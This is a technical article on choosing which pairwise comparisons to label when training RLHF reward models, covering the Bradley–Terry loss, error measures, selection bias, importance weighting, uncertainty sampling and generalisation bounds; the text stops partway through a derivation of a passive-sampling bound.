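# Choosing pairwise comparisons for reward models: training loss, generalisation and the number of labels needed

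## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the errors that matter

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, higher for behaviour that people would judge better. The behaviour might be a chatbot's response to a prompt or a simulated robot's trajectory, meaning a stretch of movement. Developers use reward models because much of what they want from such systems is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. They collect human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the chatbot or robot, called the policy, towards behaviour that scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

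The judgements usually come as comparisons, in which a labeller sees two responses to the same prompt (a pair) and picks the better one. That choice is the label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the public PRISM dataset, with a prompt about who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". The labeller preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. To turn many such labels into a reward model, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones.

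The statistics behind this are much older than RLHF. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people compare items by hidden values that they perceive with some noise, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most reward modelling now uses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), training agents on Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons of short video clips. They chose comparisons because people were far more consistent when comparing clips than when giving them absolute scores.

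### What a label costs, and how to choose the pairs

Labels were quick to collect in that early work. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds per answer. Each robot task took 700 human labels and each Atari game 5,500, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The labels covered under 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

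Long text takes far longer to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. A plain "which is better" judgement took 419 seconds on average, so 10,000 labels would take more than 1,100 hours. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cost of running the language models was negligible compared with the cost of annotation. Some researchers therefore use a large language model to label the pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents this as a way to run large controlled experiments cheaply, not as a full replacement for human judgement.

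Candidate pairs, on the other hand, cost almost nothing. Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts give 45,000 pairs, so a developer who can afford 2,000 labels needs a rule for choosing which pairs to label. This rule is called the query scheme, and there are four main kinds.

- Passive sampling: the developer draws pairs at random from a fixed distribution, for instance by sampling two responses per prompt from the current model, and has people label whatever comes up.
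- Design in advance: the developer describes every candidate pair by numerical features, usually taken from inside a language model, and picks the whole batch before seeing any label, so that the batch as a whole is informative.
- Adaptive selection from a pool: the developer refits the reward model after each label or batch and uses it to decide which of the remaining pairs to ask about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) calls this pool-based active learning. In a close relative, selective sampling, pairs arrive one at a time and the learner decides for each whether to pay for a label.
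- Adaptive selection with newly written pairs: the developer generates responses or trajectories specially in order to ask about them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, analyse the extreme case, where the learner may ask about any two inputs it likes.

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they planned to show people, ran three separately trained reward networks on all of them, and chose the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this kind of uncertainty is the most common basis for selection, though some rules also include how easy a question is to answer, how much it costs, or how different the questions in a batch are from each other.

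### The Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss

Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap of the pair, and the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of each answer depend on that gap alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A near-tie is a pair whose gap is close to zero, so its labels are close to coin flips. Thurstone's model has the same form but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Ge and colleagues treat both as cases of a general model in which the probability is some increasing function of the gap that equals one half at zero. All of these models assume that a single number per response accounts for people's choices. Real labellers can violate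 this assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they do, training on enough data recovers only the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to their preferences.

Training means choosing the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. For one label with winner W and loser L, the logistic loss (or log-loss) is

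loss = −log σ(r(W) − r(L)),

with natural logarithms. A model that gives both responses the same reward incurs a loss of 0.69. If it puts the winner ahead by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the loser ahead by 2 the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost much more than confident successes save. The simplest case is a linear reward, r(A) = θ·φ(A), where φ(A) is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of weights to learn. The gap is then θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and training becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. For LLaMA 7B, an open language model, the feature list that Liu and colleagues describe has 4,096 entries. Most of the theory concerns this linear case. In practice developers often train the whole network, features included.

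The loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, so the labels fix rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction. Since labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ between prompts without changing any preference probability, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. Rewards of 3.2 for a poem and 2.1 for a piece of code therefore don't show which is better. The constant has to be set by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to mean zero and constant spread, while Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, required the weights θ to sum to zero. The scale of the rewards is meaningful under the Bradley–Terry model, because a gap of 1 has to correspond to a 73% chance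 that the higher-reward response is preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether predictions of 70% come true about 70% of the time) and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

### Risk on the labelled pairs and risk on new ones

Suppose the developer has n labels. The empirical risk, or training loss, is the average of the logistic loss over them:

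R̂(r) = (1/n) × the sum over i of −log σ(r(W_i) − r(L_i)).

Training lowers the training loss R̂(r), but the developer cares about the population risk R(r), which is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the target distribution. The target distribution is the distribution of pairs on which the reward model is meant to be right. The generalisation gap is R(r) − R̂(r).

Nobody can compute the population risk exactly, so people estimate it from labels kept out of training. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the labels for each network and adjusted a penalty on large weights until the loss on the held-out labels was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Held-out loss estimates the risk on the target distribution only if the held-out pairs come from that distribution, as they do under passive sampling from it. If an adaptive rule picked the pairs, a random subset of them follows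 the rule's distribution instead, so estimating the risk requires a separate test set drawn from the target.

Neither risk has zero as its natural floor, because the labels are noisy. On a pair with a true gap of 1 the true reward function itself has an expected loss of 0.58. On a pair with a gap of 3 the figure is 0.19, and on an exact tie it is 0.69, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. A set of hard pairs can therefore show a high loss under a perfect reward model. Excess risk removes this floor. It is R(r) − R(r*), where r* is the true reward. (Some authors subtract the best risk within the family of functions they are fitting, which comes to the same thing when the family contains r*.)

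Pukdee and colleagues show that, provided no response is compared with itself, the expected log-loss equals a constant that depends only on how noisy the labels are, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they match. The average is over pairs as the data collector samples them, so pairs compared more often count for more.

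### From one error measure to another

Researchers measure the error of a reward model in several ways, and a bound on one measure does not automatically imply a useful bound on another. Besides excess log-loss, the common measures are the mean squared error of the reward gaps, the pair-prediction error (the share of target pairs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order) and the parameter error (the distance between the learned and the true weights). Zhu and colleagues add the true reward that a policy loses by following the learned reward, which depends on where the policy ends up as well as on average accuracy.

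Excess log-loss bounds the error in predicted probabilities. For a single pair with true probability p and predicted probability q, the expected excess log-loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is at least 2(p − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. The mean squared probability error over all pairs is therefore at most half the average excess log-loss. For example, an average excess of 0.02 guarantees a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points.

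Getting from probabilities to gaps is harder, since the logistic curve flattens out. Probabilities of 98% and 99% are nearly the same prediction, yet they correspond to gaps of 3.9 and 4.6. Pukdee and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all rewards, true and learned, lie between −B and B, so that no gap exceeds 2B. The loss then has curvature of at least c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) everywhere in the allowed range, and if the true reward is in the family being fitted,

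mean squared gap error ≤ (2/c) × excess log-loss.

With B = 1, the constant c is about 0.105, and an excess log-loss of 0.001 limits the mean squared gap error to at most 0.019. With B = 3, c drops to about 0.0025, and the same excess allows a mean squared gap error of up to 0.81. The bound is nearly useless there because labels on lopsided pairs carry little information about exactly how lopsided the pairs are. The reverse bound holds whatever the range of the rewards. The curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds one quarter, so the excess log-loss is at most one eighth of the mean squared gap error.

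Next comes the ordering of pairs. If the true gap is 0.4, the estimated gap must be off by at least 0.4 before the learned reward stops putting the better response first. In general a pair comes out in the wrong order only if the error in its gap is at least as large as the gap itself. Now pick any threshold k above zero. A misordered pair either has a true gap below k, or has a gap of k or more and hence an error of at least k. By Markov's inequality the share of pairs with a squared error of k² or more cannot exceed the mean squared error divided by k². So

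pair-prediction error ≤ (share of pairs with gap below k) + (mean squared gap error) / k².

Suppose the mean squared gap error is 0.01, the threshold k is 0.5, and 5% of pairs in the target distribution have gaps below 0.5. The bound is then 5% + 0.01/0.25 = 5% + 4% = 9%. The threshold is part of the proof, so we can choose the value that gives the lowest bound. If small gaps are evenly spread, so that 2% of pairs fall below 0.2 and 10% below 1, the bound is 27% at k = 0.2 and 11% at k = 1. The best k is near 0.58, which gives a bound only slightly below 9%.

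This guarantee is loose because it covers the worst case, in which every near-tie is predicted wrongly and the errors fall where they do the most harm. If small gaps are spread evenly as before and the error on every pair is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, the mean squared error is again 0.01, but the actual pair-prediction error would be about 0.4%. As in the bound, accuracy depends on how well the model estimates gaps and on how many target pairs are close to ties. More labels improve only the gap estimates.

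Pukdee and colleagues tested the second factor on synthetic data. They built a known reward function over 16 items and another that ranked the items identically but spaced their rewards evenly, making the smallest gap as large as possible. When labels were few, neural networks trained on comparisons generated from the evenly spaced function were substantially more accurate at ordering pairs. The advantage shrank with more labels and was largest on the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps. Both results are what we would expect from the inequality, although the experiment used only 16 items.

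A low pair-prediction error does not imply a low gap error. A model that doubles every true reward orders every pair correctly, but its error on each gap is as large as the true gap. Pair-prediction error is also hard to measure in practice, because Ge and colleagues define it against the true reward, whereas a test set contains noisy human labels. If every test pair had a true gap of 1, a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of the labels. The 27% disagreement would be label noise, and the model's pair-prediction error would be zero.

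Parameter error makes most sense for linear rewards. In a neural network quite different weights can compute the same function, so distance between weights means little. Ge and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean distance between learned and true weights. Zhu and colleagues instead weight the distance by the data. Let x_i be the feature difference of the i-th labelled pair and let Σ be the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. Their squared distance is

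(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*) = the average over i of ((θ̂ − θ*)·x_i)²,

where θ̂ is the learned and θ* the true list of weights. The right-hand side is simply the mean squared gap error on the labelled pairs. The Euclidean distance is more demanding. Its square is at most the mean squared gap error divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and that eigenvalue is small whenever the labelled pairs hardly vary in some direction.

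In an invented example, the features are correctness and length, and in every labelled pair one response is both more correct and longer, by equal amounts. A reward that counts only correctness and one that counts only length then predict the same gap on every labelled pair, so the data-weighted distance between them is zero, although the Euclidean distance is 1.41. On a new pair in which the longer response is less correct, the two rewards rank the responses in opposite orders.

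The same caution applies to the whole chain of inequalities, because each step compares averages over a single distribution of pairs. A small excess log-loss on the kind of pairs that people labelled bounds the gap error on that kind of pair. Extending the bound to a different target distribution requires a further argument about how the two distributions are related.

### Three responses and two labelled pairs

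The problem can appear with just three responses to one prompt. Suppose labellers have compared A with B and A with C many times, but never B with C. The fitted reward for A is 1.0 higher than for B and 1.1 higher than for C. The errors in these two gaps are independent, each with a standard error of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, estimating each gap this precisely takes roughly 130 labels, or about 260 in total.

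The estimated gaps for both labelled pairs are at least five standard errors from zero, so there is no serious doubt that A is the best of the three. The estimated gap between B and C is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1 in favour of B. Its standard error is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, because it combines the errors of both estimates. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.65. Assuming normal errors and a flat prior on the gap, there is about a 36% chance that C is better than B.

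The training loss barely reflects this. Changing the rewards so that A leads both B and C by 1.05 would make B and C equal, but would raise the average loss on the 260 labels by only about 0.0002. A slightly larger change would reverse the order of B and C.

How much it matters if the model ranks B and C in the wrong order depends on the error measure. If the target distribution contains the three pairs in equal shares, this mistake gives a pair-prediction error of one third. But if the true gap is 0.1 and the model estimates it as −0.1, the excess log-loss on that pair is only 0.005. A developer who only needs the best response can ignore the order of B and C. One who needs the full ranking would need about 1,600 direct comparisons of B and C to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.05.

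Spreading the same 260 labels evenly over all three pairs would have reduced the standard error for B against C from 0.28 to about 0.18. The standard errors for the other two pairs would have stayed just under 0.20, even with a third fewer direct labels each, because comparisons with the third response also provide indirect evidence about each pair. A standard error of 0.18 is still too large to resolve a gap of 0.1.

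## Why training loss can fall without the reward model improving

In the three-response example, putting B and C in the wrong order would hardly have changed the training loss, because no labelled pair compared them. Gaps like this in the labelled pairs can be much larger. The training loss depends on which pairs the query scheme picks as well as on how good the reward model is, so a developer can lower the loss just by labelling easier pairs.

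### Easy pairs and near-ties

Even the true reward function has an expected log-loss of 0.69 on exact ties. Its expected loss is only 0.09 on pairs with a reward gap of 4, where labellers prefer the better response 98% of the time. A model can therefore reach a training loss near 0.09 if its training set is full of such pairs, but if the set is full of ties, it can't get below about 0.69 without memorising the labels.

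The two kinds of pair also differ in how precisely the gap can be estimated from their labels. If a labeller prefers the first response with probability p, the variance of one label is p(1 − p). This is also the curvature of the expected log-loss as a function of the gap, and the Fisher information about the gap in one label. The standard error of a gap estimated from m direct labels is therefore roughly 1/√(m × p(1 − p)).

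| True gap | Better response wins | Lowest expected loss | Label variance | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.37 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.09 | 0.018 | about 1,400 |

If a reward model overstates the reward gap between two responses by 1, its expected loss rises by 0.12 when the responses are tied, but by only 0.007 when the true gap is 4. Low loss on easy pairs, which have large gaps, is therefore weak evidence that the model has estimated the gaps correctly.

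Easy pairs help at the start. A model that gives every response the same reward has a loss of 0.69 on a pair with a reward gap of 4, and learning the gap lowers the loss by 0.60. Much of the fall in a training curve can come from this stage. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, more easy pairs improve it little.

Suppose the true reward is 4 points for fluent text plus 1 point for a correct answer. In every labelled pair, one response is fluent and the other is garbled, and the two are equally correct. A linear reward model learns the weight on fluency and reaches a training loss of about 0.09. The labels contain no information about correctness, so a small penalty on large weights leaves the weight on correctness at zero. On the pairs that matter, where both responses are fluent and only one is correct, the model predicts a tie every time, and its loss is 0.69, compared with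 0.58 for the true reward. The loss would still be about 0.09 on new pairs of one fluent and one garbled response, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue on similar grounds for labelling near-ties. They want the reward model to order every pair correctly, so they focus on whether the confidence interval for a pair's reward gap includes zero. An estimated gap of 4 ± 1.5 settles a pair's order despite the wide interval, whereas more labels could change the order if the estimate is 0.3 ± 0.5.

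But near-ties can also use up the labelling budget. An estimate two standard errors from zero takes roughly 14 labels for a gap of 4, and 1,600 for the gap of 0.1 between B and C. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair in the pool is an exact tie, because no number of labels would settle its order. How many labels to collect for near-ties depends on the error measure, as it did for B and C.

### The bias of selected pairs

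Suppose a pool contains 90% easy pairs, on which a reward model has an average loss of 0.1, and 10% hard pairs, on which it has an average loss of 0.6. Its risk on the pool is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The average loss on the labelled pairs is 0.35 if the query scheme picks equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and 0.10 if it picks only easy ones, even though the reward model is the same in both cases.

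The bias can also change which model looks best. If a second reward model has a loss of 0.15 on easy pairs and 0.50 on hard ones, its risk on the pool is 0.185, which is worse than the first model's 0.15. But its loss on the half-and-half selection is 0.325, which is better than the first model's 0.35. Training on the selected pairs would favour the model that is worse on the pool.

The choice of which pairs to label changes the optimal reward model only when the model family cannot make the best prediction on every pair. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, analyse a single input whose label the learner requests with some positive probability. Changing that probability rescales the gradient of the expected loss at that input, but the best prediction is still the true probability of the label. A family of reward functions that contains the true reward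 can make the best prediction on every pair at once, so reweighting the pairs does not move the optimum. A more restricted family has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the query scheme determines how much each pair's error counts.

With few labels, the choice of comparisons affects even a well-specified model, because it determines which reward gaps the model estimates well. The raw training loss is a poor estimate of the population risk in any case.

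### Importance weighting and its cost

The standard repair is to weight each labelled pair by its share of the target distribution divided by its share of the labelled set. In the half-and-half selection the easy pairs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the hard pairs get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted loss is

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.15,

which is the risk on the pool again.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) turned this into an algorithm for examples that arrive one at a time. For each example, the learner computes a probability p from the example and the earlier labels, then requests the label with that probability. Each labelled example gets a weight of 1/p. Given 1,000 pairs from the pool above, the learner might label all 100 hard pairs, each with a weight of 1, and about 100 of the 900 easy pairs, each with a weight of 9. The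 weighted losses add up to 100 × 0.6 + 100 × 9 × 0.1 = 150, and dividing by the 1,000 pairs seen gives 0.15.

For any fixed reward model, this estimate is unbiased whatever rule sets the probabilities, as long as they are above zero. Its accuracy is another matter. For losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a finite set H of candidate models and query probabilities of at least p_min, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ every candidate's weighted loss is within

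(√2 / p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true risk after T examples. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.05 if the learner labels everything. It is 0.46 if the query probability may fall to 0.1, which is close to useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

Large weights are dangerous because a single rare label can add a very large loss to the total. On a pair with a gap of 4, the true reward function has a loss of 0.02 when the better response wins and 4.02 in the 2% of cases when it loses. If the query probability was 1%, the loss is multiplied by 100, so one such upset adds 402 to the total. Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this with a learner that keeps every candidate model whose weighted loss is close to the best so far. It sets the query probability to the largest difference in loss that any two of these models could have on the new example.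 A pair therefore gets a small query probability only if the remaining candidates nearly agree on it, and its large weight then multiplies a small difference. The resulting guarantee needs no minimum query probability. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives newer generalisation bounds for the same streaming setting.

Developers more often choose from a fixed pool and never label the same pair twice, which changes the weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that simply dividing by the selection probability is then biased, and that the bias may not vanish with more data. For a pool of N pairs and M labels, they give the m-th labelled pair the weight

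v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1),

where q_m is the probability with which the scheme picked that pair from those still unlabelled. With a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 1,000, a first pair picked at five times the uniform rate gets a weight of 0.28. One picked at a fifth of the uniform rate gets 4.6. Random selection gives every pair a weight of exactly 1, and so does labelling the whole pool.

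Every unlabelled pair must have some chance of being selected. If a scheme always takes the pairs with the greatest disagreement, the others have no chance, and weighting the labelled pairs cannot make up for their absence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the disagreement scores into selection probabilities, or picking pairs at random a fixed fraction of the time.

Weighting does not always add variance. If every easy pair in the example has a loss of exactly 0.1 and every hard pair exactly 0.6, a selection of 60% easy and 40% hard pairs has weights of 1.5 and 0.25. Every weighted loss is then 0.15, so a single label would give the pool risk exactly. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that the ideal scheme picks pairs in proportion to their loss. Nobody can apply it exactly, because a pair's loss depends on its label, which is not known when the pair is picked. Weighting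 also works less well when comparisons are noisy. Suppose the reward model is perfect, the easy pairs have gaps of 4 and the hard ones are exact ties. The losses then vary far more on the easy pairs than on the ties, and estimating the pool risk from a weighted half-and-half selection takes about 60% more labels than estimating it from a random sample.

### When correcting the bias makes the model worse

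Farquhar and colleagues also trained models with and without their weights. For linear regression on data that did not follow a straight line, the weights clearly lowered the test loss. They also trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify handwritten digits, using a dataset with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. The weights removed the bias from the risk estimate without increasing its variance, but the network trained with them had slightly worse test loss and accuracy. Other versions of the experiment, with clothing images, a different kind of network or balanced classes, gave results similar to or slightly worse than unweighted training.

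The proposed explanation is that two errors partly cancel. Active selection picks hard examples more often, so the unweighted loss overstates the risk. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss understates the risk. In the digit experiment the two effects were of similar size, so removing only the first left the second with nothing to offset it. In linear regression there was little overfitting to offset.

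The experiments used small networks to classify images, so they give only indirect guidance on reward models built from language models. The same mechanism could plausibly operate in those models, which are flexible enough to overfit a few thousand labels. Weights are probably most useful for a small model that uses fixed features and is unlikely to be able to represent the true reward. A developer who trains the whole network should probably try training both with and without weights. The comparison needs a test set from the target distribution, or it will favour whichever version fits the selected pairs better.

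### Faster convergence

A query scheme can also affect how many optimisation steps it takes to fit the rewards. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference labels. DPO treats β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) as the reward of response A, where π(A) and π_ref(A) are the probabilities of A under the policy being trained and the starting policy, and β is a constant. The loss is the usual logistic loss on the gap between the two responses' rewards.

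Their theorems cover a finite set of responses, each with its own parameter, and true rewards between 0 and 1. At each step the learner has the exact gradient of the expected loss. If it draws both responses uniformly, the error in every gap after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. If it uses a mixed sampler that depends on the current policy, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). This is quadratic convergence, in which the error is roughly squared at each step. After five steps the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler, a level that the uniform bound takes 29 steps to reach. Shi and colleagues also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly, so a loose proof cannot fully explain the difference.

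The mixed sampler compensates for the way the logistic curve flattens as the reward gap grows. Near the solution, the gradient from a pair approximately equals the error in its gap times the slope of the curve at that gap. The slope equals the label variance p(1 − p), so the same error produces a smaller gradient on a pair with a larger gap. Drawing pairs in proportion to 1/slope makes all the errors shrink at the same rate, and a suitable learning rate then cancels the leading term. With rewards between 0 and 1 the adjustment is mild, since a pair with a gap of 1 is drawn only 27% more often than a tie. At a gap of 4, the same formula would draw a pair 14 times as often as a tie.

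The fastest sampler in this theory oversamples easy pairs, while the label-variance calculation favours near-ties. The first result assumes exact gradients, which average over unlimited labels and so have no noise even for easy pairs. When labels are scarce, giving more weight to an easy pair's weak signal also amplifies its noise. Shi and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients. They show that, if the noise is small, mixed samplers reduce the root-mean-square gap error to at most 14 times the noise level within a few steps, but they leave open how uniform sampling compares in that case.

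The theorems do not cover generalisation to unseen responses, because each response has its own parameter and the bounds apply to every pair in the set. In experiments on language models, the adapted sampler reached a test win rate of 80.7% against the starting model on the Safe-RLHF dataset after three rounds, compared with 78.3% for DPO with pairs from the current policy and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, the win rates were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, in the same order. The prompts in these tests were new, but the reward model that scored the responses had also supplied the training labels. The gains therefore show better optimisation towards that reward model, whose judgements may not match people's.

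### Uncertainty sampling and the zero-one loss

Uncertainty sampling is the common rule of labelling the examples the current model is least sure about. For a reward model, these are the pairs whose predicted reward gap is near zero. Each such pair has a loss of about 0.69 when it is labelled, so the average loss on new labels can stay flat while the model improves.

Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain that uncertainty sampling instead optimises a smoothed version of the zero-one loss. The zero-one loss is the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong, which for comparisons means the share of labels that the reward model fails to predict. Small changes to the model affect this loss only through examples near the decision boundary, where the prediction can flip. Uncertainty sampling labels those examples,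 and the log-loss gradient has almost the same size for each of them. The average log-loss gradient over the selected examples therefore points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the smoothed zero-one loss over the whole population. "Preconditioned" means that a matrix rescales the steps. The two directions match exactly for losses that are linear near zero. For the logistic loss, they match up to an error that shrinks as the selected examples get closer to the boundary.

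Mussmann and Liang's result applies to the population from which the unlabelled examples are drawn, so it is more informative about unseen pairs than a bound on training loss would be. But they prove convergence only to a stationary point, and the zero-one loss has local minima. In a synthetic problem with four clusters, runs could end with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two examples were labelled at the start. Training on randomly chosen examples gave an error rate of about 20%.

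They then ran the rule 2,860 times on 22 real datasets, with starting sets of different sizes. Some runs ended with a lower error than training on all the data. For most datasets, though, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling at most starting sizes. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and its spread. The lesson for reward models is to start with a decent number of random pairs before selecting by uncertainty.

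A rule that queries with probability U multiplies the average gradient by U. For a single prediction score, the result is the gradient of a different loss, which Liu and Li call the equivalent loss. If the rule queries only pairs with predicted gaps between −1 and 1, the equivalent loss is the logistic loss inside that range and flat outside it. A pair with a predicted gap of 3 and a true gap of −1 therefore produces no gradient, although labels on other pairs may happen to correct the error. Liu and Li show that softer rules can also make the logistic loss non-convex, which allows poor local minima. Some combinations of rule and loss remain convex, such as a squared hinge loss with a query probability that falls slowly enough. For these combinations, they derive an error bound no larger than the corresponding bound for passive sampling with the same expected number of labels. Because both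 are upper bounds, the actual error could still be larger than with passive sampling.

*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Raj and Bach, 2021) proves convergence for a rule of this softer kind. For a linear classifier with score θ·x, the learner requests a label with probability 1/(1 + μ|θ·x|) and takes a gradient step on the squared hinge loss. If some linear classifier gets every example right by a clear margin, the expected error on a fresh example from the same stream falls in proportion to 1/n, where n counts all examples seen, labelled or not. In a synthetic test with 200,000 examples, the learner used about 40,000 labels and performed nearly as well on test data as one that used every label. *On the Convergence of Loss and Uncertainty-based Active Learning Algorithms* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same 1/n rate with a number of labels that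 grows only as √n, by sampling according to an estimate of each example's loss.

Both of these fast rates rely on labels that a linear rule can predict perfectly. Human comparisons don't meet this condition, because even a perfect reward model disagrees with some of the labels. Raj and Bach extend their analysis to noise, but when the noise is large, their bound includes a term proportional to the noise that more data does not remove.

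### Many pairs from one prompt

Training loss can also be misleading when pairs share responses. For InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The developers then turned each ranking into all possible pairs (36 for nine responses). According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shuffling these pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass.

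Each of the nine responses occurs in eight pairs, so the network could train on it in eight separate updates during a single pass over the data. The 36 labels are also far from independent, since they all follow from one ranking. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, so a ranking holds at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no answers could hold. A network that memorises which responses did well can lower the loss on later pairs without learning anything that applies to a new prompt.

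The developers fixed the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element and averaging their losses, so that each prompt produced one combined update. This changed the order and weighting of the training data but added no information. The finding is from 2022 and concerns one training set-up, so it does not show how badly newer reward models would overfit. The pairs overlap whichever model is trained on them, and this also complicates the formal error bounds, most of which assume independent pairs.

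### How to build a held-out set

To draw a test set from the target distribution, a developer has to pick prompts at random from those the reward model is meant to handle, generate responses the way they will be generated in use, and choose pairs of them at random. People should then label every chosen pair, because leaving out near-ties or pairs on which labellers disagree would change the target distribution. It is best to set the test prompts aside before active selection begins, so that the query scheme cannot use them.

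Developers should split the training and held-out data by prompt rather than by pair. Suppose 1,000 prompts with nine ranked responses each yield 36,000 pairs, and the developer holds out a random tenth of the pairs. Almost every response in the held-out pairs then also appears in the training pairs. Some held-out labels can be deduced from the training labels, because if A beat B and B beat C in the same ranking, A must have beaten C. The held-out loss would therefore partly measure memorisation. Holding out whole prompts prevents this, provided near-copies of a prompt stay on the same side of the split.

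Because pairs from the same prompt overlap, adding prompts to a test set improves its estimates more than adding pairs per prompt. One random pair from each of 1,000 prompts estimates an accuracy of 70% to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes 4,000 prompts. The noise floor is the same for every model tested on the same distribution, so the difference between two models' held-out losses estimates the difference in their excess risk.

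If labelling randomly chosen test pairs is too expensive, the developer can choose test pairs actively and apply the weights from Farquhar and colleagues. They recommend this more readily for testing than for training, because a finished model can no longer overfit to the test labels. The weights make the estimate unbiased only if each test pair had a known, non-zero chance of selection and the developer used none of the test labels to train or tune the model.

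## Error bounds when pairs are drawn at random

Passive sampling draws pairs at random from the target distribution, which avoids the bias introduced by selecting them. This makes it the easiest case in which to prove a bound on how much the population risk can exceed the training loss.

### The standard bound

Start with one reward model r, fixed before anyone collects a label. Its training loss is an average of n independent losses, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the logistic loss varies over a range of exactly 2B, and with probability 1 − δ

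|R̂(r) − R(r)| ≤ 2B × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With B = 1, 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.027.

This inequality doesn't cover a trained model, because training picked that model for its low loss on these same labels. The usual solution is to bound the deviation for all candidate models at once. For a finite set H of candidates, it is enough to replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2|H|/δ). Call the resulting bound D. Let r̂ be the trained model and r₀ the candidate with the lowest population risk. Then

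R(r̂) ≤ R̂(r̂) + D ≤ R̂(r₀) + D ≤ R(r₀) + 2D.

The middle step holds because r̂ minimises the training loss over the candidates. The other two hold because every candidate's training loss is within D of its population risk.
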